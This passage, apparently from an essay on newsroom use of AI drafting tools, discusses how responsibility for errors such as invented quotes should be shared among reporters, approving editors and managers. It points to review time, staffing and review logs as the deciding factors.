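These rules mostly put responsibility on the organisation. Under the EU Act, for example, the publisher has to disclose AI text, and a journalist working under its instructions has no separate duty. Inside the newsroom, however, individuals have often faced the most visible consequences. Ars Technica fired the reporter whose story contained invented quotes, and Mediahuis suspended Peter Vandermeersch over invented quotes in his newsletters. Both had used the tools on their own work, so it was fairly clear who should have checked it.

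Responsibility is harder to assign on a drafting desk, where one person may choose the posts, another approve the text, and managers decide how many stories to publish. Sorrentino and colleagues argue that accountability requires identifiable people, and that it becomes diffuse when newsrooms don't make clear who has authority over an AI system's work. Outside vendors make this worse because they can change the model without the editor's knowledge, although the newsroom still chose the vendor and decided to publish.

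Responsibility for an error should depend on what each person knew and could have changed. Reporters are responsible for the notes they supplied and any version they approved. If they misidentified someone in their notes, the editor may have had no way to notice. Durbin is not to blame for a story she never saw, regardless of its byline.

The approving editor is responsible for the checks they had time to make. In the warehouse example, the post showing that Dunn was the inspector was one click away. An editor who had six minutes and used them on the headline instead of opening that post made a serious mistake.

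For managers, the main issue is how much time they gave editors to check each draft. In the earlier staffing example, a single editor with two minutes per draft missed more than half of the faulty drafts. Replacing the editor would not improve that rate much, because the next one would have the same two minutes.

An editor's freedom to hold a story is a good defence for managers only if holding stories has no drawbacks for the editor. That freedom is mostly theoretical if the editor has to explain every missed story at an annual review, or if the system publishes anything left unread for five minutes. Union contracts can give staff some power to challenge such arrangements, as Politico's did in arbitration, but many newsrooms have none.

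Editors should share responsibility for errors with managers, since an editor who never expects consequences has less reason to open the sources. The review log can help distinguish a problem with one editor from an excessive workload. If most editors spend about five minutes on a draft and one spends 20 seconds, the newsroom should look first at that editor's work. If everyone spends 20 seconds, managers need to reduce the number of drafts or add people to the shift.
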